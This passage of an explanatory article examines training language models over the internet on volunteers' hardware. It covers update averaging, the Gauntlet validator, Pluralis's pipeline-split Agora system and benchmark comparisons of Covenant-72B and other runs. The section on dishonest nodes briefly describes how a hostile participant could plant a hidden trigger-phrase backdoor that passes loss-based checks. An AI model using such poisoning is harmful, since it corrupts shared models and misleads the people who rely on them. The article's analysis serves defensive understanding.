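Downloads are a bigger problem because every node needs the updates from all the others. With 20 nodes, each has to download 19 updates, or about 37 GB per round. Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and then 70 seconds of communication, on connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures don't seem consistent, because at those speeds the upload alone would take more than two minutes and the downloads would take ten. The 70 seconds would be about right if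 the speeds were in megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast, but few homes have such a connection.

Each node's download also grows with every node that joins. Beyond about 146 nodes, it would take less data to have a server average the updates and send every node the uncompressed 288 GB result. The server could compress that result too, but someone would have to run the server and pay for its traffic.

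### What is lost by training many copies

The copies drift apart between exchanges, and their average may perform worse than a single model trained on all the text. Charles and colleagues measured the difference for models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using one, two, four or eight copies that exchanged updates every 30 steps. For each model size, they kept the total amount of text the same and divided it among the copies.

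With eight copies, the loss was 3.9 percent higher than with data parallelism for the smallest model, 1.7 percent higher at 550 million parameters and 1.1 percent at 2.4 billion. The gap thus seems to shrink as models grow. With two copies, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than with data parallelism. The trend is less clear for larger models, since with four copies the gap was 0.26 percent at 2.4 billion parameters and 0.29 percent at 10 billion. Charles and colleagues predicted good settings for the 10-billion-parameter model instead of tuning them by experiment, which might explain why the gap didn't keep shrinking.

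These percentages look small, but reducing loss is expensive. Charles and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, with N parameters and M copies:

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

The training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, N, so compute grew with the square of N. Under this formula, reducing the loss by 1 percent takes about 23 percent more compute. Going from one copy to eight raises the loss by 2.4 percent, and offsetting that increase would take about 1.6 times the compute.

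Epoch AI reads the same study as showing that an eightfold increase in the number of copies multiplies the computation needed for the same progress by 1.5. It assumes that each further eightfold increase does the same. Going from one copy to 10,000 takes about 4.4 such increases, so Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 copies would need about 6 times as much computation. Charles and colleagues' formula gives a factor of almost 9. A large volunteer network would still be useful at either figure. With a factor of 6, 10,000 nodes would make as much progress as about 1,700 perfectly coordinated ones.

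But Charles and colleagues never used more than eight copies. Sarfi and colleagues went up to 32, again with the same total text, so their results can test Epoch AI's rule beyond eight. The rule predicts that going from eight copies to 32 should increase the compute needed by a factor of 1.3. The table shows the final losses for the 512-million-parameter model and the compute factors they imply under Charles and colleagues' formula. For SparseLoCo, it uses the best result among the different amounts of data sent.

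| Steps between exchanges | DiLoCo loss, 8 → 32 copies | Compute factor | SparseLoCo loss, 8 → 32 copies | Compute factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 2.76 → 2.82 | 1.5 | 2.70 → 2.77 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2.81 → 2.93 | 2.3 | 2.78 → 2.88 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 2.87 → 3.05 | 3.4 | 2.82 → 3.02 | 4.0 |

All six factors are higher than predicted. With 100 steps between exchanges, quadrupling the number of nodes barely speeds up training, because reaching the same loss takes about four times as much computation. SparseLoCo generally has a lower loss than DiLoCo, but adding copies doesn't clearly increase its loss any less.

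This test probably exaggerates the problem for a large run. The model was small, and training lasted 2,445 steps, so with 100 steps between exchanges the copies combined their work only 24 times. Sarfi and colleagues also reused settings they had tuned for exchanges every 15 steps. The conversion is also approximate because it applies a formula from one set of experiments to another.

Douillard and colleagues' original experiments used up to 64 copies, and each additional copy added more text and computation. Going from eight copies to 64 therefore meant eight times as much training, but perplexity improved only from 15.02 to 14.96. Averaging isn't necessarily the cause, because a model with 150 million parameters may have had little left to learn by then.

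Epoch AI's factor of 6 could easily be too low, especially if slow connections force long gaps between exchanges. It could also be about right for very large models, which seem to tolerate averaging better. Eight copies are too few to extrapolate to 10,000 with much confidence either way.

Another difficulty with using thousands of copies is that, in Charles and colleagues' fits, the best total batch size grows only with the 0.34 power of the number of copies. If that continued, going from eight copies to 10,000 would increase the best batch about elevenfold, so each copy would have less than a hundredth as much text to process per step. The nodes would finish their local steps sooner and spend a larger share of their time communicating. The obvious remedy is to use fewer copies and run each on more hardware. Covenant-72B did this, with at most 20 copies contributing to an update, but it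 is hard to do with gaming cards in separate homes.

### Faulty and dishonest nodes

In a plain average, a single bad update can outweigh all the others. Suppose 19 nodes send roughly the same update, g, and another sends −39g. The average is (19g − 39g) / 20 = −g, so the shared model moves in the opposite direction from the one it should. A node can also distort the average by accident, for example if a numerical error fills its update with huge values. Some participants may also cheat for money. The Covenant-72B run let anyone join and paid people for useful contributions through a blockchain, which gave them a reason to copy someone else's update instead of training.

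Lidin and colleagues' simplest defense is to limit each update's norm, which is its length when all its values are treated as one vector. They scale the updates relative to the median norm so that nobody can dominate the average just by sending large numbers. In the example above, the hostile update would shrink to about −g and the average would be (19g − g) / 20 = 0.9g, so the attacker would slow training by a tenth instead of reversing it. This defense works only while most participants are honest, because a hostile majority could also control the median.

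An update can have a normal length and still be useless, so the organizers also used a scoring system called Gauntlet. A program called the validator measures the model's loss on a small batch of text before and after applying one node's update. The node's score depends mainly on how much the loss falls. The validator tests only some of the nodes in each round and keeps a rating for each one, much like a chess rating, so a single lucky or unlucky test has little effect. It also runs quick checks on every node, such as whether the node's copy matches the current shared model.

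To catch copying, the validator assigns each node particular text to train on. If a node trained on its assigned text, its update should reduce the loss more on that text than on other text. If the opposite happens, the node gets a negative score. On average, about 24 nodes submitted updates in each round and the validator selected 17 of them. The extra nodes were ready to replace any that dropped out.

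Running everything twice, as BOINC often does, would have doubled the computation needed for training. Gauntlet adds much less because it tests whether an update helps without repeating the work that produced it. But someone has to run a validator with the full model, and the other participants have to trust that validator's choices. Gauntlet also measures only the loss on samples of text. An attacker might train a node properly and add a small change to its update that makes the model misbehave when a rare phrase appears. That update could still lower the loss on ordinary text and get a good score.

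### Every node needs the whole model

All the methods in this section require each node to hold and train a complete copy of the model. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for two running averages that AdamW needs. A gaming card with 24 GB of memory can therefore hold

24 billion bytes / 16 ≈ 1.5 billion parameters

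The practical limit is somewhat lower because the card also has to store intermediate results. Newer cards with 32 GB would allow about 2 billion parameters.

By the same estimate, a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1,150 GB, or 48 of the 24 GB cards in one place. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200 data-center chips. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take almost 450 gaming cards. Its mixture-of-experts design doesn't lower that number, because a node still has to store all the weights. People can save memory by using less precise numbers or keeping some data in the computer's main memory, which usually slows training. These methods might make room for a model several times larger, but not 50 times larger.

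Volunteers may not add much when a model fits on one card. Charles and colleagues follow a common rule of training on 20 tokens of text per parameter. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, that is 30 billion tokens and 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 could complete in about eight days at 40 percent utilization. Companies often train small models on far more text. Training on the 18 trillion tokens in Open Athena's dataset would take one H100 about 13 years, so pooled gaming cards could save a lot of time. But the result would be a very good small model, and companies already give away plenty of those. It wouldn't bring open-weight models any closer to the best closed ones. To train a much larger model at home, hobbyists would have to divide its layers among their machines.

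## Splitting one model across home graphics cards

Petals divides a finished model's layers among volunteers' machines, a method called pipeline parallelism. People can train a new model in much the same way. The main difference is that signals also have to travel back through the chain.

At 16 bytes per parameter, training a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes about 138 GB of memory, almost six times what a 24 GB gaming card has. Splitting the model into seven "stages", or groups of consecutive layers, and putting one on each card reduces this to about 20 GB per card.

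The startup Pluralis Research built a system of this kind, called Agora. In May and June 2026, it used Agora with outside contributors to train Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system works.

### One passage of text through the pipeline

Each node in Agora holds one stage of the model on its graphics card. Separate programs called trainers supply the text and carry signals between nodes. Trainers hold no weights and need no graphics card.

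A trainer sends a passage of 4,096 tokens to a node in the first stage. The node looks up a vector of 5,120 numbers for each token, and its layers adjust these vectors. The trainer collects the adjusted vectors, called activations, and passes them to a node in the second stage. This continues until the last stage, which predicts each next token and calculates the error.

The last-stage node then calculates the gradient for its own weights and keeps it. It also calculates how changes to the activations it received would affect the error, and returns that result to the trainer. The trainer passes it to the node in the previous stage, which does the same, and so on back to the first stage.

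Nodes recompute their intermediate results during the backward pass instead of storing them from the forward pass. The trainer keeps a copy of each stage's input and sends it again for this step. This raises the computation needed for training from about 6 FLOP per weight per token to 8, but it saves memory and makes nodes easier to replace.

A single passage keeps only one stage busy at a time, so Pluralis ran 745 trainers at once. Several nodes hold copies of the same stage and process different passages. When the nodes in a stage have together processed 2,048 passages, or about 8.4 million tokens, each node updates its own weights. Each step took about 50 seconds in the Pluralis-8B run.

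### Why wider models suit slow connections

In pipeline parallelism, nodes with wider layers spend more of their time computing and less of it waiting for data. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "square-cube law". In a simple model where both the data and the layers are n × n matrices, multiplying two of them takes about n³ operations, but the result has only n² numbers to send. Similarly, doubling the width of a language model's vectors doubles the numbers a node has to send per token, but roughly quadruples its computation, because a typical layer has about 12 × width² weights.

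Ryabinin and colleagues tested this with data-center cards on 500-megabit-per-second connections. They measured the share of time the cards were busy, with and without a 100-millisecond round-trip delay, which is roughly the delay between continents.

| Width of the vectors | Busy, no added delay | Busy, 100 ms delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 768 (BERT base) | 18% | 3% |
| 4,096 | 32% | 15% |
| 12,288 (GPT-3) | 82% | 60% |

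Hobbyists can't take full advantage of this, because wide layers also need more memory. One layer of GPT-3's width has about 1.8 billion parameters and would take 29 GB to train at 16 bytes per parameter, which is too much for a 24 GB card unless some of the data goes in the computer's main memory. Newer gaming cards also compute faster than the cards in this test, so on the same connection they would spend a larger share of their time waiting for data.

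In a larger experiment, Ryabinin and colleagues trained a model on 400 low-powered cards in reclaimable cloud servers. Its learning curve was similar to that of ordinary training on 128 much faster chips. The model reused each set of weights in 16 layers, so it had only a billion parameters but needed as much computation as one with 13 billion. With this design, the cards reached 92 percent of the speed they would have had with a perfect network, compared with only 46 percent for ordinary layers, even though the system compressed activations to 8 bits per number. Home connections are often slower than those between the cloud servers, so they need much stronger compression.

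### Compressing the signals about 100-fold

At 32 bits per number, the activations for one passage in Pluralis-8B would take up

4,096 tokens × 5,120 numbers × 32 bits ≈ 671 million bits

and need 3.4 seconds to cross a connection of 200 megabits per second. The median contributor's node took less than 0.3 seconds to process a passage, so it would have spent most of its time waiting.

Pluralis's solution comes from *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025). Each layer in a language model adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it, so after several layers the vector is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added. Ordinarily, a layer can change the vector in any of 5,120 independent directions. A subspace network restricts all layers to the same small set of directions, about 51 in Pluralis-8B. About 51 numbers are then enough to describe the total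 change, however many layers have contributed to it.

Let X be the activations, with one row per token, and T the fixed part of the tokens' starting vectors, which both nodes can look up. U is a 5,120 × 51 matrix whose columns are the permitted directions, all perpendicular to one another and of length one. The sender calculates

C = (X − T)U

and the receiver recovers the activations with

X = CUᵀ + T

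The starting vectors also have a trainable part, but it stays within the same 51 directions, so C includes it. The message shrinks to 4,096 × 51 × 32 ≈ 6.7 million bits, which takes 0.03 seconds at 200 megabits per second and 0.11 seconds at 60, a typical home upload speed. Nodes can use the same matrix to compress the signals on the way back. Earlier layers can't change the activations in any other direction, so the discarded part of the signal wouldn't have affected their weights.

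The receiver gets exactly the activations the sender had, but the compression requires a more restricted model than an ordinary one. Without the restriction, Pluralis-8B would have about 12 billion parameters instead of 8.6 billion.

Researchers disagree about how much this reduces model quality. Ramasinghe and colleagues report no loss of quality, including in a test with an 8-billion-parameter model split across four regions. In *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism*, Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) found that subspace networks did substantially worse than uncompressed models trained on the same amount of text. Their method lets each boundary between stages learn its own set of directions. With 16-fold compression of a 150-million-parameter model, its loss stayed within about 0.08 of the uncompressed model's, while the gap for subspace networks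 was much larger. On models of up to a billion parameters, it beat subspace networks by about 5 percent on downstream tests.

Both groups were testing their own inventions, and larger models may tolerate stronger compression. The Pluralis-8B run doesn't settle the question, because Avraham and colleagues compared it with a run on a conventional cluster that used the same restriction. That comparison can show losses from slow connections and unreliable nodes, but not from the restriction itself.

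### Averaging 5 percent of the weights

Copies of the same stage diverge between exchanges, as DiLoCo's copies of a whole model do. In Pluralis-8B, an ordinary layer had about 315 million parameters, or 10 billion bits, which would take 50 seconds to transfer at 200 megabits per second. Each contributor's stage had four layers.

Agora uses a method called AsyncSPARTA. Every 20 steps, the nodes in a stage average only 5 percent of their weights. They choose a different 5 percent each time, so they average every weight once every 400 steps. Nodes that have processed more passages count for more in the average.

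As in Streaming DiLoCo, the nodes keep training in the meantime, so their weights have changed by the time the result arrives. Each node therefore applies only the difference between the average and its own earlier value:

new weight = current weight + (average − weight at the start of the round)

Suppose a weight was 1.00 at the start of the round, the average is 0.96, and local training has since moved the weight to 1.03. The formula gives 1.03 + (0.96 − 1.00) = 0.99, which moves the weight toward the average while keeping the local progress. Overwriting the weight with 0.96 would erase that progress.

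A contributor's node sent about 1.45 billion bits per averaging round, or only 1.5 megabits per second when spread over the 16 minutes between rounds. The activations and returning signals need up to about 40 megabits per second if a node handles three passages a second in each direction. But the averaging traffic comes in bursts, so a node would need about 186 megabits per second to complete it in ten seconds while processing passages. Pluralis required a download speed of at least 200 megabits per second, a round-trip delay of no more than 80 milliseconds, 24 GB of graphics memory and 80 GB of main memory. Many gaming computers have a suitable card, but few have that much main memory.

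### Slow, failed and new nodes

In a fixed pipeline, one slow node holds up all the others, and one crash stops training. SWARM instead chooses a new route for each passage of text, and Agora follows the same principle. A trainer keeps a running total of the work it has given each node, adjusted for the node's speed, and sends the next passage to the node with the lowest total. Faster nodes therefore get more passages. If a node doesn't respond, the trainer avoids it for a while and tries another node running the same stage.

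Small details of this system can matter a lot. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes an earlier run in which new nodes went to the front of the queue, as in SWARM, so that trainers could quickly measure their speed. Slow nodes kept joining and leaving, and each time they joined, they got work ahead of faster ones. Pluralis fixed this by putting new nodes at the back of the queue.

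The backward pass is harder to reroute. Between averaging rounds, two copies of a stage have slightly different weights, so a gradient calculated on one copy doesn't exactly match activations from the other. Agora therefore sends the signal back through the same nodes whenever it can. In a test with a billion-parameter model, the loss after 8,000 steps was about 0.4 lower with this method than with a new route back, which is a large difference. If a node has disappeared, the trainer can use another copy of the stage because it still has the stage's input.

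SWARM had no such remedy for a crash on the way back and had to process the text again from the start. In *Go With The Flow*, Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025) had the nodes find the last working machine before the gap and the first one after it, then recompute only the missing part. Their system also plans routes to reduce delays across the whole network, while SWARM picks the best next node each time. With machines of unequal capacity and a 10 percent chance of crashing, their system averaged 2.5 minutes per small batch, compared with 4.5 for SWARM. The test simulated 18 nodes on five graphics cards, and SWARM's times varied so much that the exact gain is uncertain.

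A new node can also set back training. When it joins Agora, it downloads a saved copy of its stage, which is usually out of date by the time the download finishes. Averaging those old weights with the other nodes' weights would undo some of their progress. For its first 400 steps, the new node therefore only receives averaged weights, which is long enough to refresh every weight once. For the next 100 steps, it also processes text so that its AdamW optimizer can build up suitable running averages, but its own weights are still left out of the averaging.

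At 50 seconds per step, the warm-up takes almost seven hours. A card lent only overnight would spend most of the night on it and have to repeat it the next evening. Agora therefore needs people who leave their machines on for days, whereas SETI@home volunteers could contribute useful work within a few hours.

### Tests of robustness

To test training on uneven nodes, Avraham and colleagues split a billion-parameter model into four stages and slowed some nodes' connections until the fastest processed about ten times as many passages as the slowest. The loss generally tracked that of a run with equal nodes, none of which left. In a harsher phase with longer delays, 7 of 36 new nodes repeatedly failed to complete the averaging and shut themselves down. Training slowed for a while but recovered.

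This is encouraging, but all the nodes in the test had the same professional card, and each of the two middle stages had eight permanent nodes. The 10:1 ratio describes how much work the nodes did. A real mixture of old and new gaming cards might cause other problems, for example with memory.

A separate test deliberately made nodes fail during averaging. Training slowed markedly while fewer than about 85 percent of the expected nodes completed each round, and it sped up again once the faulty nodes were gone. In a stage with 16 nodes, three persistent failures would bring the share below 85 percent. The 85 percent figure comes from a single run, so it is only a rough guide.

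Nodes that leave seem to do less harm than nodes that stay and keep failing, since a departed node is no longer expected to take part and its weights can't drift further. In Agora, a node now shuts itself down after failing two of its last three averaging rounds.

These tests don't show that a stage can have hundreds of copies. During the Pluralis-8B run, the last stage limited the speed of the whole pipeline, but Pluralis capped it at 16 nodes because it expected additional copies to drift apart and slow learning by more than the added speed would make up for. A larger network would probably have to divide its model into more stages instead, and each new stage adds a round trip for every passage.

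### What Pluralis still controls

Agora is permissionless in the sense that anyone with suitable hardware can apply, but a central service controls admission. It checks each node's hardware, connection and software, assigns the node to a stage that needs more nodes, and limits how quickly nodes join. It also issues temporary credentials that nodes use to recognize one another. Pluralis can remove a participant by not renewing its credentials. Other central programs monitor the run and alert the company when something goes wrong.

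Pluralis ran the first and last stages entirely on its own cloud machines, which provided about 30 percent of the network's rated computing power. The last stage is especially demanding because it must score all 128,256 possible next tokens. The company also kept four nodes in each of the five middle stages, and only these did the averaging. Contributors sent their weights to these nodes and received the results. If a contributor had done the averaging and left halfway through, part of the stage would have gone without an average that round. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that "this run was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes".

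Some of this may be temporary. Subspace compression makes the first stage light enough that contributors might be able to run it, and the last stage's extra work matters less in larger models. Replacing the admission service looks harder. Checking that a node runs unmodified software is a weak form of verification, as Snewin concedes of Pluralis's earlier system, and a network without an organizer would need another way to detect dishonest participants. The Covenant-72B project could test a node's update by measuring whether it improved the model. In a pipeline, each node trains only one stage, so the same test would need nodes from every other stage to cooperate.

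Decentralization also caused delays. Nodes find each other through a directory stored across the participants' machines. When outside contributors joined, directory operations initially took nine to ten times as long.

### Dividing a layer's experts instead

Pipeline parallelism runs into another limit with the strongest open-weight models, because each stage must hold at least one full layer. DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers average 11 billion parameters each. At 2 bytes per parameter, one layer's weights would nearly fill a 24 GB card and leave almost no room for training, so hobbyists would have to split individual layers across cards.

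Mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 offer a natural way to do that. Most of their weights belong to "experts", separate blocks within a layer, and the model uses only a few experts for each token. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPES, a method that assigns different experts to different nodes. Each node trains the shared parts of the model and its own experts, leaving the other experts unchanged. The nodes periodically average the shared parts and exchange their updated experts.

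Of the four numbers that ordinary training stores for each parameter in this accounting, a node needs only the weight itself for experts it doesn't train. If S is the number of shared parameters, E the number in all the experts and Eᵢ the number in node i's own experts, the memory needed is proportional to

ordinary training: 4(S + E)

SPES: 4S + E + 3Eᵢ

In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, 16 experts and 16 nodes, this cut memory per node from 55 GB to 35 GB and total communication by a third.

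An expert doesn't learn from tokens sent to it by nodes that aren't responsible for training it. SPES partly makes up for this early in training by periodically moving each expert's weights slightly toward those of the experts most similar to it. This raised a billion-parameter model's average score on eight benchmarks from 49.0 to 51.0. Conventional training on the same 50 billion tokens scored 50.0 and DiLoCo 49.8, so SPES was at least competitive at this small scale. A 2-billion-parameter model trained with SPES on 500 billion tokens scored only 35 percent on a set of difficult science questions, while Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-0.6B, trained on 72 times as much text, scored 46.

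SPES doesn't solve the memory problem for hobbyists, because every node still stores the whole model. At 4 bytes per parameter, the weights of a 6-billion-parameter model would fill a 24 GB card. Even the 35 GB used in the test wouldn't fit on a 32 GB gaming card, and Zhang and colleagues used 48 GB professional cards. Their nodes were connected at 17 gigabits per second, almost 300 times a typical home upload speed. A home version would have to store only some of the experts on each node and send tokens to the nodes with the experts they need. That would bring back the heavy traffic within each layer that SPES avoids.

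### Who has the finished model

Avraham and colleagues describe Agora as a way to train models that contributors own collectively, and they write that no single party ever has the full weights. This is true of the contributors, because each of their nodes holds one stage, they can't run the first or last stage, and the trainers hold no weights. But Pluralis had nodes in all seven stages and regularly saved the weights to cloud storage, so it could put the whole model together.

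Pluralis's researchers have also proposed "Unextractable Protocol Models", which are meant to stop anyone from extracting usable weights from the nodes. People could then use a model only through the network that trained it, so the contributors could charge for access and recover their costs. That could attract far more computing power than asking for donations.

It would also mean that the model wasn't open-weight, so hobbyists couldn't build on it at home. The model would stop working if all the nodes holding any one of its stages left, and its users would face the kind of delays that make Petals slow. Contributors could instead agree to publish the weights when training ends, but then anyone could run the model without paying them. A project that recruits people by promising a share of the income therefore has a reason not to release its model, however open the training was.

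## Models pre-trained over the internet and how good they are

Since 2024, several groups have used methods like these to pre-train models with billions of parameters over the internet. The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, and Nous Research trained Consilience on a network called Psyche. Covenant AI later trained Covenant-72B, and Pluralis ran Node-0 and then Pluralis-8B.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who could join | Hardware per node | MMLU | HellaSwag |
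| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants | 8 H100s | 32.7 | 70.3 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants | – | 24.2 | 63.7 |
| Node-0 | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | Anyone with suitable hardware | Consumer graphics card | – | – |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with suitable hardware | At least 8 B200s | 67.1 | 80.6 |
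| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone with suitable hardware, 60 nodes at a time | Gaming or professional card | – | – |

The company measured the FLOP figure for Pluralis-8B itself, and the others are calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens. The scores are from Lidin and colleagues, who tested all the models with the same software. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on subjects ranging from school mathematics to law. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Both have four options per question, so guessing gives a score of about 25 percent.

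Covenant-72B is the largest and strongest of the five, but its participants needed data-center servers. The two Pluralis runs come much closer to using hardware that hobbyists own, and their models are about a ninth as large.

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 servers at once, each with eight H100s. It chose who could take part, so it had less need for a system like Covenant AI's Gauntlet to defend against cheating. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for 8.3 minutes, so they spent 82 percent of the time training.

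INTELLECT-1 scored below Llama 2 7B, a smaller model that Meta released in 2023, on all seven benchmarks in Lidin and colleagues' comparison. The gap was less than half a point on two sets of science questions but nine points on MMLU. Meta used about 40 percent more computation, which could explain some of the difference.

Consilience scored even lower than INTELLECT-1 on every benchmark, despite having four times as many parameters and using almost five times the computation. Its MMLU result is no better than guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Lidin and colleagues tested a version saved from the first run while the project was still going. The training text also included computer code and many languages other than English, which these benchmarks don't test. Even so, the result is a good reason not to judge these projects by computing power alone. A volunteer network can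 supply a great deal of computation and still produce a weak model if the organizers choose the wrong data or settings.

For its next model, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect started from a model that Alibaba had already pre-trained and used scattered machines for reinforcement learning instead.

### Who trained Covenant-72B

At least 70 different nodes contributed to Covenant-72B over the run, about 17 at a time. Each node was a server with eight B200s. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so 17 servers are equivalent to about 300 H100s. Each server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can draw more than 10 kilowatts, so very few people could keep one at home. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) gives the wrong impression of this hardware by describing the participants as anonymous people on home internet connections.

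Lidin and colleagues' settings also give a rough idea of how long training took. In each round, a node ran 30 steps, each on a batch of 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. That is 11.8 million tokens per node, or about 200 million for 17 nodes. Reaching 1.1 trillion tokens would take around 5,500 rounds of 21 minutes each, or about 80 days without interruptions.

The nodes spent 94.5 percent of that time in the training phase, but they used only about 24 percent of their chips' rated speed, compared with perhaps 40 percent in a well-run data center. Processing 11.8 million tokens with a 72-billion-parameter model takes about 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Over 20 minutes, that comes to 4.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, from eight chips with a combined rating of about 18 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

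Participation was also lower than Covenant AI had planned for. Training normally reduces the size of the model's updates on a schedule, and with fewer nodes, the schedule would have ended before the model had processed its target amount of text. Covenant AI therefore paused the reduction for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. Money probably affected how much people contributed, since the network paid them in its own cryptocurrency. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, token prices and the cost of B200 GPUs left participants little room to improve their performance, and performance stopped improving as it had in earlier, smaller runs.

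### How good Covenant-72B is

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained on conventional clusters. These were Meta's Llama 2 70B, from 2023, and K2, an open model from the LLM360 project (unrelated to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2).

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
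| FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Average | 69.6 | 69.3 | 71.3 |

The two ARC tests and OpenBookQA contain school science questions. PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande are mostly about everyday common sense.

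Overall, Covenant-72B roughly matches K2 with slightly less computation and comes within two points of Llama 2 70B with a little over half the computation. This is the best evidence so far that training a large model over the internet doesn't have to make it much worse, which INTELLECT-1 and Consilience had left in doubt.

The result that gets the most attention, beating Llama 2 70B on MMLU, is weaker evidence about the training method. Covenant AI used DCLM, a collection of quality-filtered web text that other researchers made after Meta had trained Llama 2. In the last phase, it switched to 14 billion tokens of even better material, about 27 percent of which was instructions and answers. Lidin and colleagues say this phase improved scores on harder tasks and slightly reduced them on some easier ones. They attribute Covenant-72B's lower scores on HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and WinoGrande mainly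 to data and training choices, which could just as well explain its higher scores on other tests. But they also saw gains on MMLU and the ARC tests in small experiments that compared SparseLoCo with ordinary training on the same data, so the method itself may have helped a little.

To make a chatbot, Covenant AI fine-tuned the model on another 14.8 billion tokens without using the network of participants. The chatbot follows precise instructions better than the K2 and Llama 2 chatbots, scoring 64.7 on a test called IFEval against their 45.5 and 40.7. It also scores highest of the three on MATH, a set of competition problems, with 26.3 percent. But it scores lower than K2 on grade-school arithmetic problems, 63.9 to 79.0, and lowest of the three on two tests of multi-step reasoning.

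None of these models was close to the best open-weight models of March 2026. *ImportAI 449* says people would have been pleased to use a model like Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it might seem old-fashioned in 2026. The difference is clearest in mathematics. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported that its open-weight model R1 had solved 97.3 percent of 500 problems selected from the MATH benchmark. R1 writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and Covenant AI deliberately left such examples out of its fine-tuning data. Covenant-72B also processed only 2,048 tokens at a time during pre-training, about three pages of text, and fine-tuning extended this to 8,192.

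Computing power accounts for part of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, both released a few months before Covenant-72B, took about nine and twelve times as much compute to train, respectively. If Llama 2 70B is a fair match for Covenant-72B, the largest permissionless run produced a comparable model about 32 months after Meta did. At the time, the best open-weight models from companies were about four months behind the best closed ones.

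Later, in September 2026, Open Athena began a conventional project, with one donor, to train a model that needs about five times as much computation as Covenant-72B. Open Athena describes the run as the largest ever conducted openly with live results.

### After Covenant-72B

Covenant AI left Bittensor, the blockchain network it had used to coordinate the run, within weeks of releasing the model. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* reports that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of asserting authority over Covenant AI's subnet, its part of the network. Bittensor's token fell 15 percent. Steeves had co-written the paper that introduced Gauntlet, so the split was between people who had built the system together. It separated the organizers from the network of participants they had assembled, but people could still use the model because Covenant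 AI had already published the weights, including versions saved during training, under a license that allows free use.

The people who remained renamed the subnet Teutonic and planned to train a model with a trillion parameters, according to BlockEden.xyz. The Teutonic models that have appeared on Hugging Face are much smaller. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a model produced by a competition in which each participant trained the current best version further and submitted the result. A submission replaced the current best version only if it was clearly better at predicting text.

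This competition resembles the way Leela Zero chose its Go networks. Participants don't need to exchange updates during training, and nobody has to trust them, since anyone with the weights can measure whether a submission is better. But the competition keeps only the winner's work. If 20 participants train for a day and the best submission wins, the model gets about one participant's worth of training. That makes the competition an inefficient way to pool hardware, though it might still help if it leads someone to find a better method or dataset.

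greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* presents a larger starting point, a mixture-of-experts model with about 110 billion parameters. Its weights are random, so it can't do anything useful yet. It also uses only about 7.3 billion parameters for each token. Training it on a trillion tokens would take around 4.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of what Covenant-72B needed, even though the model sounds bigger.

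### Pluralis's runs on smaller machines

Pluralis opened Node-0 to the public in 2025, and more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards took part. Snewin reports connections as slow as 80 megabits per second, close to a typical home upload speed. Nodes had to average compressed gradients at every step, but this failed so often that Pluralis let the copies drift apart instead of repeating failed rounds. Some nodes averaged with only a tenth of their peers.

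For Pluralis-8B, the company changed the averaging method and set stricter entry requirements. It also excluded the most powerful data-center chips to show that the system didn't depend on them. The run lasted from May 14 to June 23, 2026, and had 60,000 steps. Only Pluralis's own machines took part in the first 5,000. After that, 330 contributor nodes from 176 operators joined at various times.

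Avraham and colleagues counted 612 clients, identified by internet address, that tried to join the run. Pluralis admitted 208 of them at least once. It allowed only 60 contributor nodes at a time, 12 for each of the five middle stages, and the run reached that limit within two days. Clients retried automatically and sent 3.3 million requests in total. Those that got in waited a median of 5.8 hours, while half of those that never got in stopped trying within 8 minutes.

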